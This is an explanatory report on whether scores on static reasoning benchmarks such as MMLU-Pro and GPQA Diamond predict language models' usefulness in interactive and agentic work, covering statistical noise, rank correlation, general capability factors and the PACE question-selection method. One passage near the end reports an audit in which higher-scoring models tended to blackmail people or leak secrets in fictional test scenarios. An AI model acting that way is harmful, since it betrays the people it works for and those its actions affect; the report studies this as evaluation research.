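# Do general reasoning benchmark scores predict how useful a language model is in interactive settings?

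## What the benchmarks measure and what it means to predict usefulness

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. ChatGPT and Claude are chat services built on such models. Developers, buyers and journalists compare the models mainly by their scores on benchmarks. They most often quote static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The tester gives the model each question once, in full, and marks the reply. Two of the best-known static benchmarks are MMLU-Pro, with about 12,000 exam questions from fourteen subjects, and GPQA Diamond, with 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

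Most people instead talk with a language model or give it a job that takes many steps, such as fixing a program or handling a customer's complaint. Researchers have asked whether models that score higher on the question sets also do better at this kind of work, and their answers appear to conflict.

A buyer who wants a model to answer customers' messages has to decide whether a lead on a reasoning benchmark matters for that work. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on GPQA Diamond by 95.2% to 93.4%, but Claude Fable 5.1 led on MMLU-Pro by 92.4% to 89.1%. Both results come from Vals AI, a company that tests many developers' models under one procedure (*GPQA Diamond*, 2026; *MMLU Pro*, 2026).

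### How the tests work

MMLU-Pro grew out of an older test, MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Students collected its 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States medical licensing exam. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and each has four options. In the original procedure, the tester shows the model up to five solved examples and then the new question, and counts the letter from A to D that the model rates most probable as its answer. Random guessing scores 25%. The largest version of GPT-3, the leading model at the time, scored 43.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8%, but this figure relies on guesses where exam statistics were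 missing.

Hendrycks and colleagues described MMLU as a measure of the knowledge a model acquires in pretraining, the initial stage in which it learns to predict text, and of its ability to apply that knowledge. Other researchers had proposed judging models on the text they write, but nobody had a standard way to grade such text, so Hendrycks and colleagues used multiple choice, which is simple to mark. Much of the later argument about benchmarks stems from this choice of an easily marked format over judging what models write.

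By 2024 the leading models were clustered at 86 or 87% on MMLU. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder version. The team ran eight small models on the original questions and removed the 5,886 that more than four models answered correctly. They added harder problems from a science teaching website and two existing collections of university-level problems. GPT-4-Turbo wrote extra wrong options, and human experts removed faulty items. The new test has 12,032 questions, 83% of them with ten options, so guessing earns only a little over 10%. The model is given five worked examples and reasons in writing before choosing a letter. A script then searches the reply for the answer and picks an option at random if it finds none.

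Writing out its reasoning raised GPT-4o's score by 19 points on MMLU-Pro but only 1.5 points on MMLU. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that MMLU-Pro requires reasoning, while MMLU mostly requires recall. But in their analysis of 120 GPT-4o mistakes on MMLU-Pro, experts attributed 39% to faulty reasoning and 35% to missing specialist knowledge, so a model's score still depends in good part on what it knows. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that multiple-choice questions may miss depth of comprehension that open-ended answers would show, and that open-ended answers are closer to real use.

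David Rein and colleagues designed GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) to be hard to answer by searching the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists wrote 448 questions with four options each. Other specialists in the same field, who had doctorates or were working towards them, got 65% right. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, even though they could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average. GPQA Diamond consists of the 198 questions that both specialist checkers answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. Vals AI says the aim is to test deep understanding and reasoning rather than recall or search.

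Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from another independent tester, lists 65% beside the Diamond scores as the level of human experts, but that figure comes from the larger question set. A question entered Diamond only if both specialists had answered it correctly, so 65% is too low a bar for the subset, and the claim that a model is "better than experts" is weaker than it looks.

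### Where the best models stand

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the test came out. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, which means it missed about seven questions. The highest MMLU-Pro score Vals AI recorded is 92.4%, by Claude Fable 5.1. Vals AI has since archived both tests and no longer runs them on new models because they are saturated, meaning the best models score so high that the tests barely distinguish them. On its GPQA Diamond list, 26 models score above 90%, and the highest and lowest of these scores are 5.3 points apart, or about ten questions.

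The research group Epoch AI reached the same conclusion about GPQA a few months earlier in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), and extended it to most text-only tests with short, easily marked answers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that tests designed to stay hard for years now saturate in months. MMLU-Pro holds up slightly better than GPQA Diamond, for a statistical reason discussed below.

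### What an interactive setting adds

An interactive setting is any use in which the outcome depends on several exchanges. The model may interact with a person, tools such as a search engine or a command line, or a simulated user (a second language model instructed to play a customer). Researchers call a benchmark agentic when the model has to pursue a goal over many steps with tools and the tester scores only the final result.

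One of MMLU's medical questions illustrates how much more a model has to do in an interactive setting. The question describes a 33-year-old man who has just had his thyroid removed. It gives his calcium, albumin and parathyroid hormone levels and states that the surgeons had to tie off several vessels on the left side of his neck. The model has to identify which damaged vessel accounts for the findings. If the same man is at home with a chatbot, he may type only that his fingers tingle. Nobody has picked out the relevant facts for the model, so it has to notice that information is missing, ask about recent operations, and keep track of his answers. If it can use tools, it may have to find his discharge letter, and recover if it opens the wrong one. It also has to explain the problem well enough that he understands he needs treatment today.

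Model-alone accuracy is how often the model is right when it gets the whole task without a user in between. User-with-model accuracy is how often a person who consults the model ends up with the right answer. A model can have excellent model-alone accuracy even if the people who consult it often reach wrong answers.

Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, compared benchmarks with the tasks people do every day. They used a survey of more than 18,000 Danish workers and a dataset covering over four million prompts to Claude. They sorted the tasks into six kinds: summarising, technical help, reviewing work, structuring data, generating text and finding information. They found suitable existing benchmarks for only four of the six. They argue that current evaluation concentrates on separate tasks and neglects clarification over several turns, context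 and implied meaning. The sorting and matching rest on the two researchers' judgement. Poor coverage also doesn't settle whether scores predict usefulness, since scores on a test can predict performance on tasks it doesn't contain.

Interactive settings also differ a good deal. A medical chatbot may have to reassure a worried patient, while a coding agent has to use tools that a tutor may never need. A static score could therefore predict success in one setting but not in another.

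### Four meanings of "predict"

Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on a static benchmark, and then resolve 50%, 48% and 46% of real customer requests. The benchmark predicted the order of the models correctly but was badly off on the size of the gaps, since each ten-point gap on the benchmark became a two-point gap in requests resolved. It was also off on the absolute success rate, by 40 points for the best model. We also couldn't tell from the scores which requests would go wrong.

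Different decisions need different forecasts. A buyer who will take the best model at any price only needs to know how the models rank. If price matters, the buyer also needs to know how much better one model is than another. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, lists at two and a half times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol in Vals AI's tables, so a buyer would want to know how much more often it succeeds. A hospital deciding whether to let patients use any model at all needs to know how well the models perform in absolute terms, because the best of several unsafe systems is still unsafe. Someone designing a service that passes difficult requests to human staff needs a forecast for each request, which an average score can't supply. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 both score 93.43% on GPQA Diamond, equivalent to 13 misses each, but the scores don't show whether they missed the same questions.

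Studies that seem to disagree are often testing different predictions. Epoch AI's correlations between benchmarks show how similarly the benchmarks order and space models. A randomised trial in which members of the public consult chatbots about medical decisions measures how well those users do in absolute terms. Benchmark scores can be highly correlated even if people using the models make poor medical decisions.

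### Standard error

Some of the apparent conflict comes from noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of questions that could have been on it. A different sample would have given a somewhat different score. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the standard error, which is the typical size of that wobble, is

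SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. At 90% correct this gives 2.1 points on GPQA Diamond and 0.3 points on MMLU-Pro. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so a score of 90% on GPQA Diamond means somewhere between about 86% and 94%. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on eight models released between 2023 and 2025 and got standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points. The scores that developers or a third party had published for those models differed from Epoch AI's by at most 2.8 points, within the noise in every case.

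GPT-5.6 Sol's lead on GPQA Diamond is 1.8 points, or three or four questions. The standard error of a difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here 2.3 points. The interval for the lead therefore runs from about −2.8 to +6.3 points, which includes zero. Claude Fable 5.1's lead on MMLU-Pro is 3.3 points, and its standard error is about 0.4, so the lead is far too large to be explained by chance in the choice of questions. (The formula is only approximate there because Vals AI averages the fourteen subject scores instead of pooling all the questions.) The two tests don't really contradict each other, because GPQA Diamond is too short to show much.

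Miller recommends comparing the two models question by question, because both answer the same questions and tend to get the same hard ones wrong. If their results correlate at 0.5, the value in Miller's worked example, the standard error of the GPQA Diamond lead falls from 2.3 to 1.7 points, which is still too large to establish which model ranks higher. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that this paired comparison, combined with averaging over repeated answers, can detect differences several times smaller than the usual method can.

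The formula leaves out other sources of error. When Wang and colleagues tried 24 reasonable wordings of the prompt, MMLU-Pro scores typically spanned about 2 points, and at most 3.7, far more than the 0.3 from sampling. Messing (2026), as summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

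### Rank correlation and range restriction

Most studies of prediction compare many models at once and report a correlation. Rank correlation measures how far two orderings of the same models agree, from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With no ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

where n is now the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The table takes ten entries from Vals AI, chosen for illustration, with ranks within each group of five in brackets.

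| Group | Model | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide range | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.2% (1) | 89.1% (1) |
| | GPT 5 | 85.6% (2) | 86.5% (2) |
| | GPT 4.1 | 65.4% (3) | 80.5% (3) |
| | GPT 4o | 53.8% (4) | 72.6% (4) |
| | GPT 4o Mini | 44.2% (5) | 62.7% (5) |
| Near the top | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.5% (1) | 91.0% (2) |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.2% (2) | 89.1% (4) |
| | Grok 4.6 | 94.7% (3) | 89.4% (3) |
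| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.4% (4) | 92.4% (1) |
| | Kimi K3 | 92.9% (5) | 88.0% (5) |

In the first group, every d is zero, so ρ is 1. In the second, the squared differences add up to 14, so ρ is 1 − 84/120, or 0.3. The tests and the tester are the same for both groups, which differ only in how spread out the models are.

Statisticians call this effect range restriction: a correlation falls when the comparison covers only models with similar scores. For the ordinary correlation r there is a formula. Let u be the ratio of the narrower spread to the full one, with spread measured as the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average. The part of the outcome that tracks the test score has a share r² of the variance, and it shrinks by u². The unexplained part, 1 − r², stays as large as before. The correlation in the narrow group is then

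r′ = ru / √( 1 − r² + r²u² )

If r is 0.9 and u is 0.2, r′ is about 0.38. A u of 0.2 is realistic. On Vals AI's GPQA Diamond list, the standard deviation is 16.8 points across all 138 models and 3.4 points across the 55 that score 84% or more, which makes u almost exactly 0.2. Across the 26 models above 90%, the standard deviation is 1.4 points, less than the standard error of any one of their scores. For those models, u is 0.08, and a correlation of 0.9 over the full list would shrink to about 0.17.

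The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter everywhere, which is only roughly true of real scores. It still shows why a high correlation across five years of models is little help in choosing between two current ones, and why the test and the task may be related even if the correlation among current models is low.

Comparing models within a narrower range of sizes can also reverse a correlation, as well as weaken it. *BenchScope* (2026) compares scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, with scores on MuSR, which tests reasoning over short stories. The correlation is about +0.5 across a wide range of model sizes, but −0.68 among 111 models with between 14 and 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Range restriction can't flip the sign of a correlation, so it doesn't explain this difference. Larger models do better on both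 tests, but among models of similar size, those that are better at one tend to be worse at the other.

### One general ability, or a distraction

Some researchers expect static benchmarks to predict a great deal because they think a single general ability drives most of what models can do. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed scores on twelve benchmarks for 96 configurations, each consisting of one model at one reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or work with tools. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, at 0.79 on average, and one statistical dimension, known as a general capability factor, accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. If this factor reflects a real ability, scores on a physics test can help predict how well a model does office work, even though the tasks are different.

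Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, doubts that reading. Benchmark scores are distinct from the capability behind them, and in Kearns's analysis the dominant factor looks largely like a proxy for model size. Bigger models do nearly everything better, which would produce strong correlations across the whole field without explaining the differences between models of the same size.

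In *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist who works on AI support for patients, argues that very few people ask a language model to solve competition mathematics or the kind of science question found in MMLU and GPQA. Reiter says models often write things that upset patients, but no standard test covers emotional tact, so the field treats tact as unimportant and nobody funds a test for it. Reiter would like more human evaluation and more measurement of real-world impact, but doesn't reject question sets entirely, and recommends MMLU-Pro over MMLU to a journalist who has to report a benchmark of this kind.

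A benchmark can predict usefulness even if few users ask questions like the ones it contains. If a general ability exists, a model with a clearly higher MMLU-Pro score should also tend to do better at a bank's help desk, where customers don't ask about quantum states. A stronger objection is that benchmarks neglect qualities such as tact and knowing when to ask a question. If developers focus on whatever is easy to mark, scores can rise without a matching gain in these qualities, and a correlation measured on older models will overstate how well scores predict the usefulness of newer ones.

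## How far one general ability explains benchmark scores

If one general ability lies behind most benchmark scores, different benchmarks should rank models in roughly the same order. Epoch AI compared model rankings on each pair of 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. (Its account of the method gives the number of benchmarks as 15.) When it sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs across categories. So a benchmark typically predicts how models rank in another category nearly as well as it predicts how they rank in its own.

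### Principal component analysis

Seventeen benchmarks make 136 pairs, too many to examine one at a time. Principal component analysis summarizes the scores with a few weighted sums that capture most of the differences between models. The table shows invented scores for five models on three tests, followed by the two main components of those scores.

| Model | Science questions | Coding | Customer service | First component | Second component |
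|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 30 | −2.54 | −0.27 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | −0.42 | 0.27 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 50 | −0.42 | 0.27 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 70 | 1.69 | 0.80 |
| E | 80 | 70 | 50 | 1.69 | −1.07 |

The analyst first rescales each test to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a test with widely spread scores doesn't count for more than the others. The next step is to correlate every pair of tests. Science and coding correlate at 0.90 here, and customer service correlates with each of them at 0.67. These numbers form a matrix R. The analyst then looks for the weights w, with squares adding up to 1, that make the weighted sum of the three scores vary as much as possible from model to model. The solution satisfies

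R w = λ w

where λ is the variance of the weighted sum. The weights come out at 0.60 for science, 0.60 for coding and 0.53 for customer service, with λ = 2.5. Three rescaled tests have a total variance of 3, so this first component captures 2.5/3, or 83%, of the variation.

The same search, restricted to sums uncorrelated with the first, gives a second component that contrasts customer service (weight +0.85) with the other two tests (−0.38 each). It accounts for 13% of the variance, and a third component accounts for the remaining 3%.

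The first component captures 83% of the variation in the table, but it doesn't help in choosing between the two best models, D and E, because they have the same score on it. D is 20 points better at customer service, and E is 10 points better at each of the other two.

In a table this small, the largest component would be big even if the numbers were random. Analysts therefore use a check called parallel analysis, in which they repeat the calculation on many random tables of the same shape and keep only the real table's components that are larger than chance would produce.

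Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies the method to benchmarks created since 2023. The first component captures about half of the variance, and every benchmark has a positive weight on it. GPQA Diamond, a static science test, has the largest weight, at 0.30, so it is closely tied to a model's overall standing. SWE-bench Verified, an agentic benchmark in which models fix bugs in real software, has a weight of 0.23. Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled each gap using the five most similar models, which probably makes the data look more orderly than they are.

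The second component is only borderline significant. Its largest positive weights are on agentic benchmarks, including The Agent Company (simulated office work) and two tests of operating a computer. Its largest negative weights are on two vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude, while the five lowest are all from OpenAI. The component is small, but it is directly relevant to interactive use because models depart most clearly from their general level on agentic tasks.

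Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability has to be developed separately, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. The correlations would look much the same in both worlds, but a skill that no developer had worked on would keep up with the benchmark scores only in the deep world. Epoch AI takes the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's emphasis on agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

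### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No model has taken every test, and new benchmarks keep replacing saturated ones, so a plain average would depend on which tests a model happened to take. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a way round this. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks, using the models that took several of them to work out which are harder. The approach comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues, and borrows from the theory of school examinations. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as

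score = 1 / ( 1 + e^(−α(C − D)) )

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope, which sets how sharply the benchmark separates models near its own level. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. In Epoch AI's example, two benchmarks have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on the first and 25% on the second. A model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the observed scores, then fixes the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

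The formula gives each model a single capability score, C, so it assumes a general capability factor from the start. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with individual benchmarks, but this is weaker evidence for such a factor than it seems, because the index is calculated from those benchmarks. Epoch AI's finding that one number per model reproduces the scores well is better evidence, because the fit would be poor if abilities were unrelated. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a highly specialised model may score low on the index despite being very capable in its own field, and that developers can inflate their models' scores by optimising for particular benchmarks.

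The same method can show where a model departs from its general level. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the difficulties and slopes but re-estimates capability from the mathematics or software benchmarks alone. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general index of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models have scored above their general level in software through most generations. They have scored below it in mathematics, although Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within a point.

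Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, found a similar pattern with a simpler method, fitting a line to predict GPQA Diamond scores from SWE-bench Verified scores for 34 models from ten developers. On average, Anthropic's models scored 6.9 points lower on GPQA Diamond than their coding scores predicted, and Google's scored 5.5 points higher. Most of these scores came from the developers themselves, but the similar result still makes it less likely that Epoch AI's borderline second component was an artifact of one dataset.

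### The same factor in other data

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, assembled scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025. Only 42% of the possible scores were available, so the main analysis covers the 19 models with scores on all of MMLU, GPQA Diamond, two mathematics tests and a short coding test. The first component explained 90% of the variance, compared with the 40 to 60% typical of human intelligence tests. But all five benchmarks are static, and Krakauer had SWE-bench Verified scores for only about a fifth of the models, so the 90% figure is little evidence about agentic work.

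*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. That is close to the 79.4% in Zhu's analysis, but both used scores from Artificial Analysis, so the results aren't independent. Other researchers have found more than one factor. Kearns describes an analysis of 29 models in which the largest factor, comprehension, explained only 33% of the shared variance, and Zhu cites another that found eight factors across 60 models. The number of factors depends partly on the rule for deciding which are large enough to keep.

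A more practical test is held-out prediction, which means forecasting the scores of models that weren't used to fit the forecast. Zhu predicted each of the four work-like benchmarks from a model's average on the other eleven benchmarks. This forecast explained 77% of the variation, compared with 46% for a forecast from release timing and scale alone. The general factor therefore carries information about work-like tasks beyond the fact that newer models are better. However, the eleven predictors included the other three work-like benchmarks, and Zhu didn't test the forecast without them.

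*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models predict the behaviour of groups of people, a skill that seems very different from answering exam questions. Models receive questions from 20 datasets of surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices, and estimate what share of a given population chose each answer. A score of 0 means the model did no better than assuming all answers were equally popular, and 100 means a perfect match. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with MMLU-Pro and 0.86 with GPQA Diamond. The correlation was 0.71 with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between two answers, and 0.48 with a competition mathematics test.

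This is probably the most striking case of a static score predicting performance on a different task. But SimBench is also a static test made up of self-contained multiple-choice questions, and predicting how a population answers a survey is different from helping one confused customer. The best model scored only 40.8 out of 100, so the high correlation describes how the models compare and doesn't mean that any of them predicts people well.

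One result also fits poorly with the idea that a single ability explains both SimBench and MMLU-Pro scores. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason in writing before it answered lowered its SimBench score from 34.6 to 33.1, and giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet a budget for reasoning lowered its score from 40.8 to 39.5. Written reasoning raised GPT-4o's MMLU-Pro score by 19 points. These are different models, but it seems that a change can greatly improve one score without improving the other.

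### Models from different years

Epoch AI points out that differences in release dates inflate its correlations. The models with scores on METR Time Horizons, a test of how long a task an AI can complete, range from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would rank Claude Opus 4.5 above GPT-2 XL. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other tests.

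This effect is large because models are improving quickly. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On the steeper benchmark in the example above, a 13-point gain raises a model's score from 20% to 80%. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Zhu reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between general capability and release date across 757 models.

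One way to correct for release dates is to subtract the typical score for models of each date from the scores on each benchmark, then analyse what is left. When Krakauer did this, the first component fell from 90% to 77% of the variance. In Zhu's data, the first factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the change runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Newer models are better partly because they are more capable in general, so the adjustment also removes real improvement. A substantial general factor remains in both datasets, so release dates account for some of the correlation but apparently not most of it.

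Zhu then forced the date-adjusted scores into three factors and measured how strongly each benchmark was tied to each factor, which is called its loading. GPQA Diamond had a loading of 0.95 on an academic factor and 0.01 on the factor that contained the agentic benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported only one factor, and the three forced factors were strongly correlated, so it is only a hypothesis that GPQA Diamond scores don't predict agentic performance among models of the same age. Testing it would require a larger sample.

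Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened over time. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance in scores among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among models since September 2024. The second figure is based on four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a change.

Krakauer also finds that the benchmarks tend to correlate negatively once the first component is removed, at −0.24 on average, and reads this as specialisation hidden by the general factor. But most of that average results from removing the component. The component weights the five tests almost equally, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero, and five quantities that add up to zero correlate at about −0.25 on average. The negative average is therefore not evidence of specialisation, though the pattern among particular pairs of tests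 may still be informative.

### Small samples and the choice of metric

The SimBench correlations are based on only eight models, so chance could have affected them substantially. An approximate 95% interval for a correlation r can be found by converting r to z = artanh(r), adding and subtracting 1.96/√(n − 3), and converting both results back. With n = 8, the interval is about 0.70 to 0.99 for the 0.94 correlation with MMLU-Pro, and −0.34 to 0.89 for the 0.48 correlation with competition mathematics. Because these intervals overlap, we can't firmly conclude from eight models that MMLU-Pro is the better predictor.

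The correlation between two benchmarks can change greatly with the set of models tested. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, an audit of agent-safety benchmarks, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four of these benchmarks on up to 22 models and measured the models' MMLU and GPQA Diamond scores themselves under one procedure. In one of the benchmarks, R-Judge, a model reads records of what other agents did and judges whether each record is unsafe. Specificity is the share of harmless records that the model judges harmless. R-Judge specificity correlated with MMLU at 0.85 across the first nine models, but at 0.16 across twenty.

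The result also depends on how one scores R-Judge. The table gives the correlations across the same twenty models.

| R-Judge metric | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Specificity | 0.16 | 0.07 |

F1 combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on unsafe and harmless records. Both give credit for catching unsafe records, and specificity does not. F1 is the benchmark's official metric, but labelling every record unsafe scores 0.69 on it, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. Depending on the metric, the same runs give a correlation between MMLU and safety judgement of 0.76 or 0.16, so they could be used to argue either that MMLU predicts safety judgement or that it doesn't.

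A second reversal involved AgentHarm, which measures how far an agent carries out harmful tasks. R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety correlated at −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but at +0.02 across 18 models. When Wang, Han and colleagues drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

In the audit, Wang, Han and colleagues also compared each model's average standardised score on two static benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA Diamond, with its success on 40 retail customer service tasks from τ²-bench, in which the model talks to a simulated user and operates the shop's systems. The rank correlation was 0.60 across 20 models. The same approximate formula gives an interval of about 0.2 to 0.8, so the relationship is very likely real but could be weak or strong.

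Models that scored higher on the same average tended to behave worse in fictional scenarios that gave them a chance to blackmail someone or leak secrets. The correlation between the average and good conduct was −0.44, but it weakened to −0.16 when the team expanded the comparison to 40 models. The ability that helps a model complete a customer's request may not make it better behaved.

### Choosing between two current models

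A correlation can be turned into the chance of picking the better of two models. If scores on two tests follow a joint bell curve with correlation r, the model that leads on one test also leads on the other with probability

½ + arcsin(r)/π

If two models are picked at random from the whole field, Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73 implies that the one scoring higher on one benchmark has about a 76% chance of scoring higher on another. If the models' scores are only a fifth as spread out, as they are near the top of GPQA Diamond, the narrower range lowers the correlation to about 0.21 and the chance to about 57%. The chance rises with the size of the lead, so the general factor is good evidence that someone replacing a two-year-old model with a current one can expect an improvement on most tasks.

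Even the general index may not show which of two models released around the same time is more capable. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 came out about two weeks apart in spring 2025. Epoch AI puts them at 144.6 and 147.1 on the ECI, with overlapping 90% intervals.

Predicting one particular score is harder still. In Amin's data, SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond correlate at 0.72, but the 95% range for a single model's GPQA Diamond score, given its SWE-bench Verified score, is 16 points either way. Someone buying a coding agent would want to predict the coding score from the GPQA Diamond score, and Amin's figures imply a margin of about 23 points for that prediction. The five best coding models were within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, while their GPQA Diamond scores were spread over 9.1 points. Choosing among those five by GPQA Diamond score would therefore have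 made little difference to the coding score.

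## Predicting agent performance from short questions

A benchmark score weights every question equally, but some questions may be much better than others at predicting how well a model works as an agent. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) searched 19 static benchmarks for the questions that best predict scores on agentic benchmarks. Using 100 questions for each agentic benchmark, they predicted the scores of held-out models to within 3.8 points on average.

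Song and colleagues wanted to reduce the cost of agentic testing, which requires a working software environment and many calls to the model for each task. At the prices they list for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one run of the four agentic benchmarks they studied costs about $1,270, while the four sets of 100 questions cost about $6.

One of the four is GAIA, in which an agent answers factual questions by browsing the web and using other tools. The other three involve software: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multimodal (bug reports that include screenshots or diagrams) and SWT-Bench. In SWT-Bench, the agent writes a test that fails while a bug is present and passes once the bug is gone.

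### How PACE chooses its questions

Song and colleagues start with a matrix X that has a row for each of 14 models and a column for each of about 44,000 questions. Each entry is one model's score on one question. They also have each model's average score on the target, the agentic benchmark they want to predict.

Each question's rating is its rank correlation with the target. The invented example below has five models and four questions, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Many models tie on each question, so tied models share their average rank, and the rank correlation is the Pearson correlation of these ranks.

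| Model | Agentic score | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| C | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| D | 60% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| E | 70% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| Rank correlation with agentic score | | 0.87 | −0.87 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

The average score on the four questions does not predict agent performance here, although Q1 alone separates the two weakest agents from the other three. PACE ignores the sign of a question's correlation with agent performance, so it rates Q2, which only the weaker agents get right, as highly as Q1. Q3 does not help because every model gets it right.

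The other rating comes from a singular value decomposition, the calculation that underlies principal component analysis. It rewrites the matrix as

X = U Σ Vᵀ

which breaks the table into separate patterns. For each pattern, U holds a weight for every model, V holds a weight for every question, and Σ gives the pattern's strength. Song and colleagues keep the strongest patterns and add up the squares of a question's weights in them. The total is the question's leverage, h. A question has high leverage if it contributes a lot to the main patterns in the whole table, whatever the target is.

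PACE then draws up two lists. The local list contains the questions with the largest correlation |ρ|, and the global list contains those with the largest product h × |ρ|. Together they hold 100 different questions. For each list, a regression finds weights w that turn a model's results x into a predicted agentic score,

ŷ = w · x

with the smallest possible squared error across the models used for fitting. The final prediction is a weighted average of the two lists' predictions.

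With so many questions and so few models, some questions will correlate with the target by chance. If none of the 44,000 questions had any connection with the target, roughly a hundred would still correlate with it at 0.75 or more, positively or negatively, across 13 models. Song and colleagues therefore test the method by leaving out each of the 14 models in turn. They choose the questions and fit the weights using the other 13, then predict the missing model's agentic score.

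Lasso, a standard method that chooses questions and weights in a single step, reached an average rank correlation of 0.99 on the models used to fit it, but only 0.46 on held-out models. PACE's correlation fell less, from 0.91 to 0.81.

PACE also allows for noise in the agentic scores, which come from a few hundred tasks each. Song and colleagues redraw the tasks at random 300 times, allowing repeats, and fit the regression to all the resulting averages. Without this step, the average rank correlation on held-out models drops from 0.81 to 0.66.

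### How well the predictions did

The table gives the results for held-out models. The last column is the share of pairs in which PACE correctly picked the better agent, using a separate regression on the same questions.

| Target | Mean error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
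| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

Fourteen models make 91 pairs, so PACE ranks about 14 pairs in the wrong order on a typical target. That is good enough for a developer deciding which of several models to run through a full agentic test, but risky for a buyer choosing between two closely matched models.

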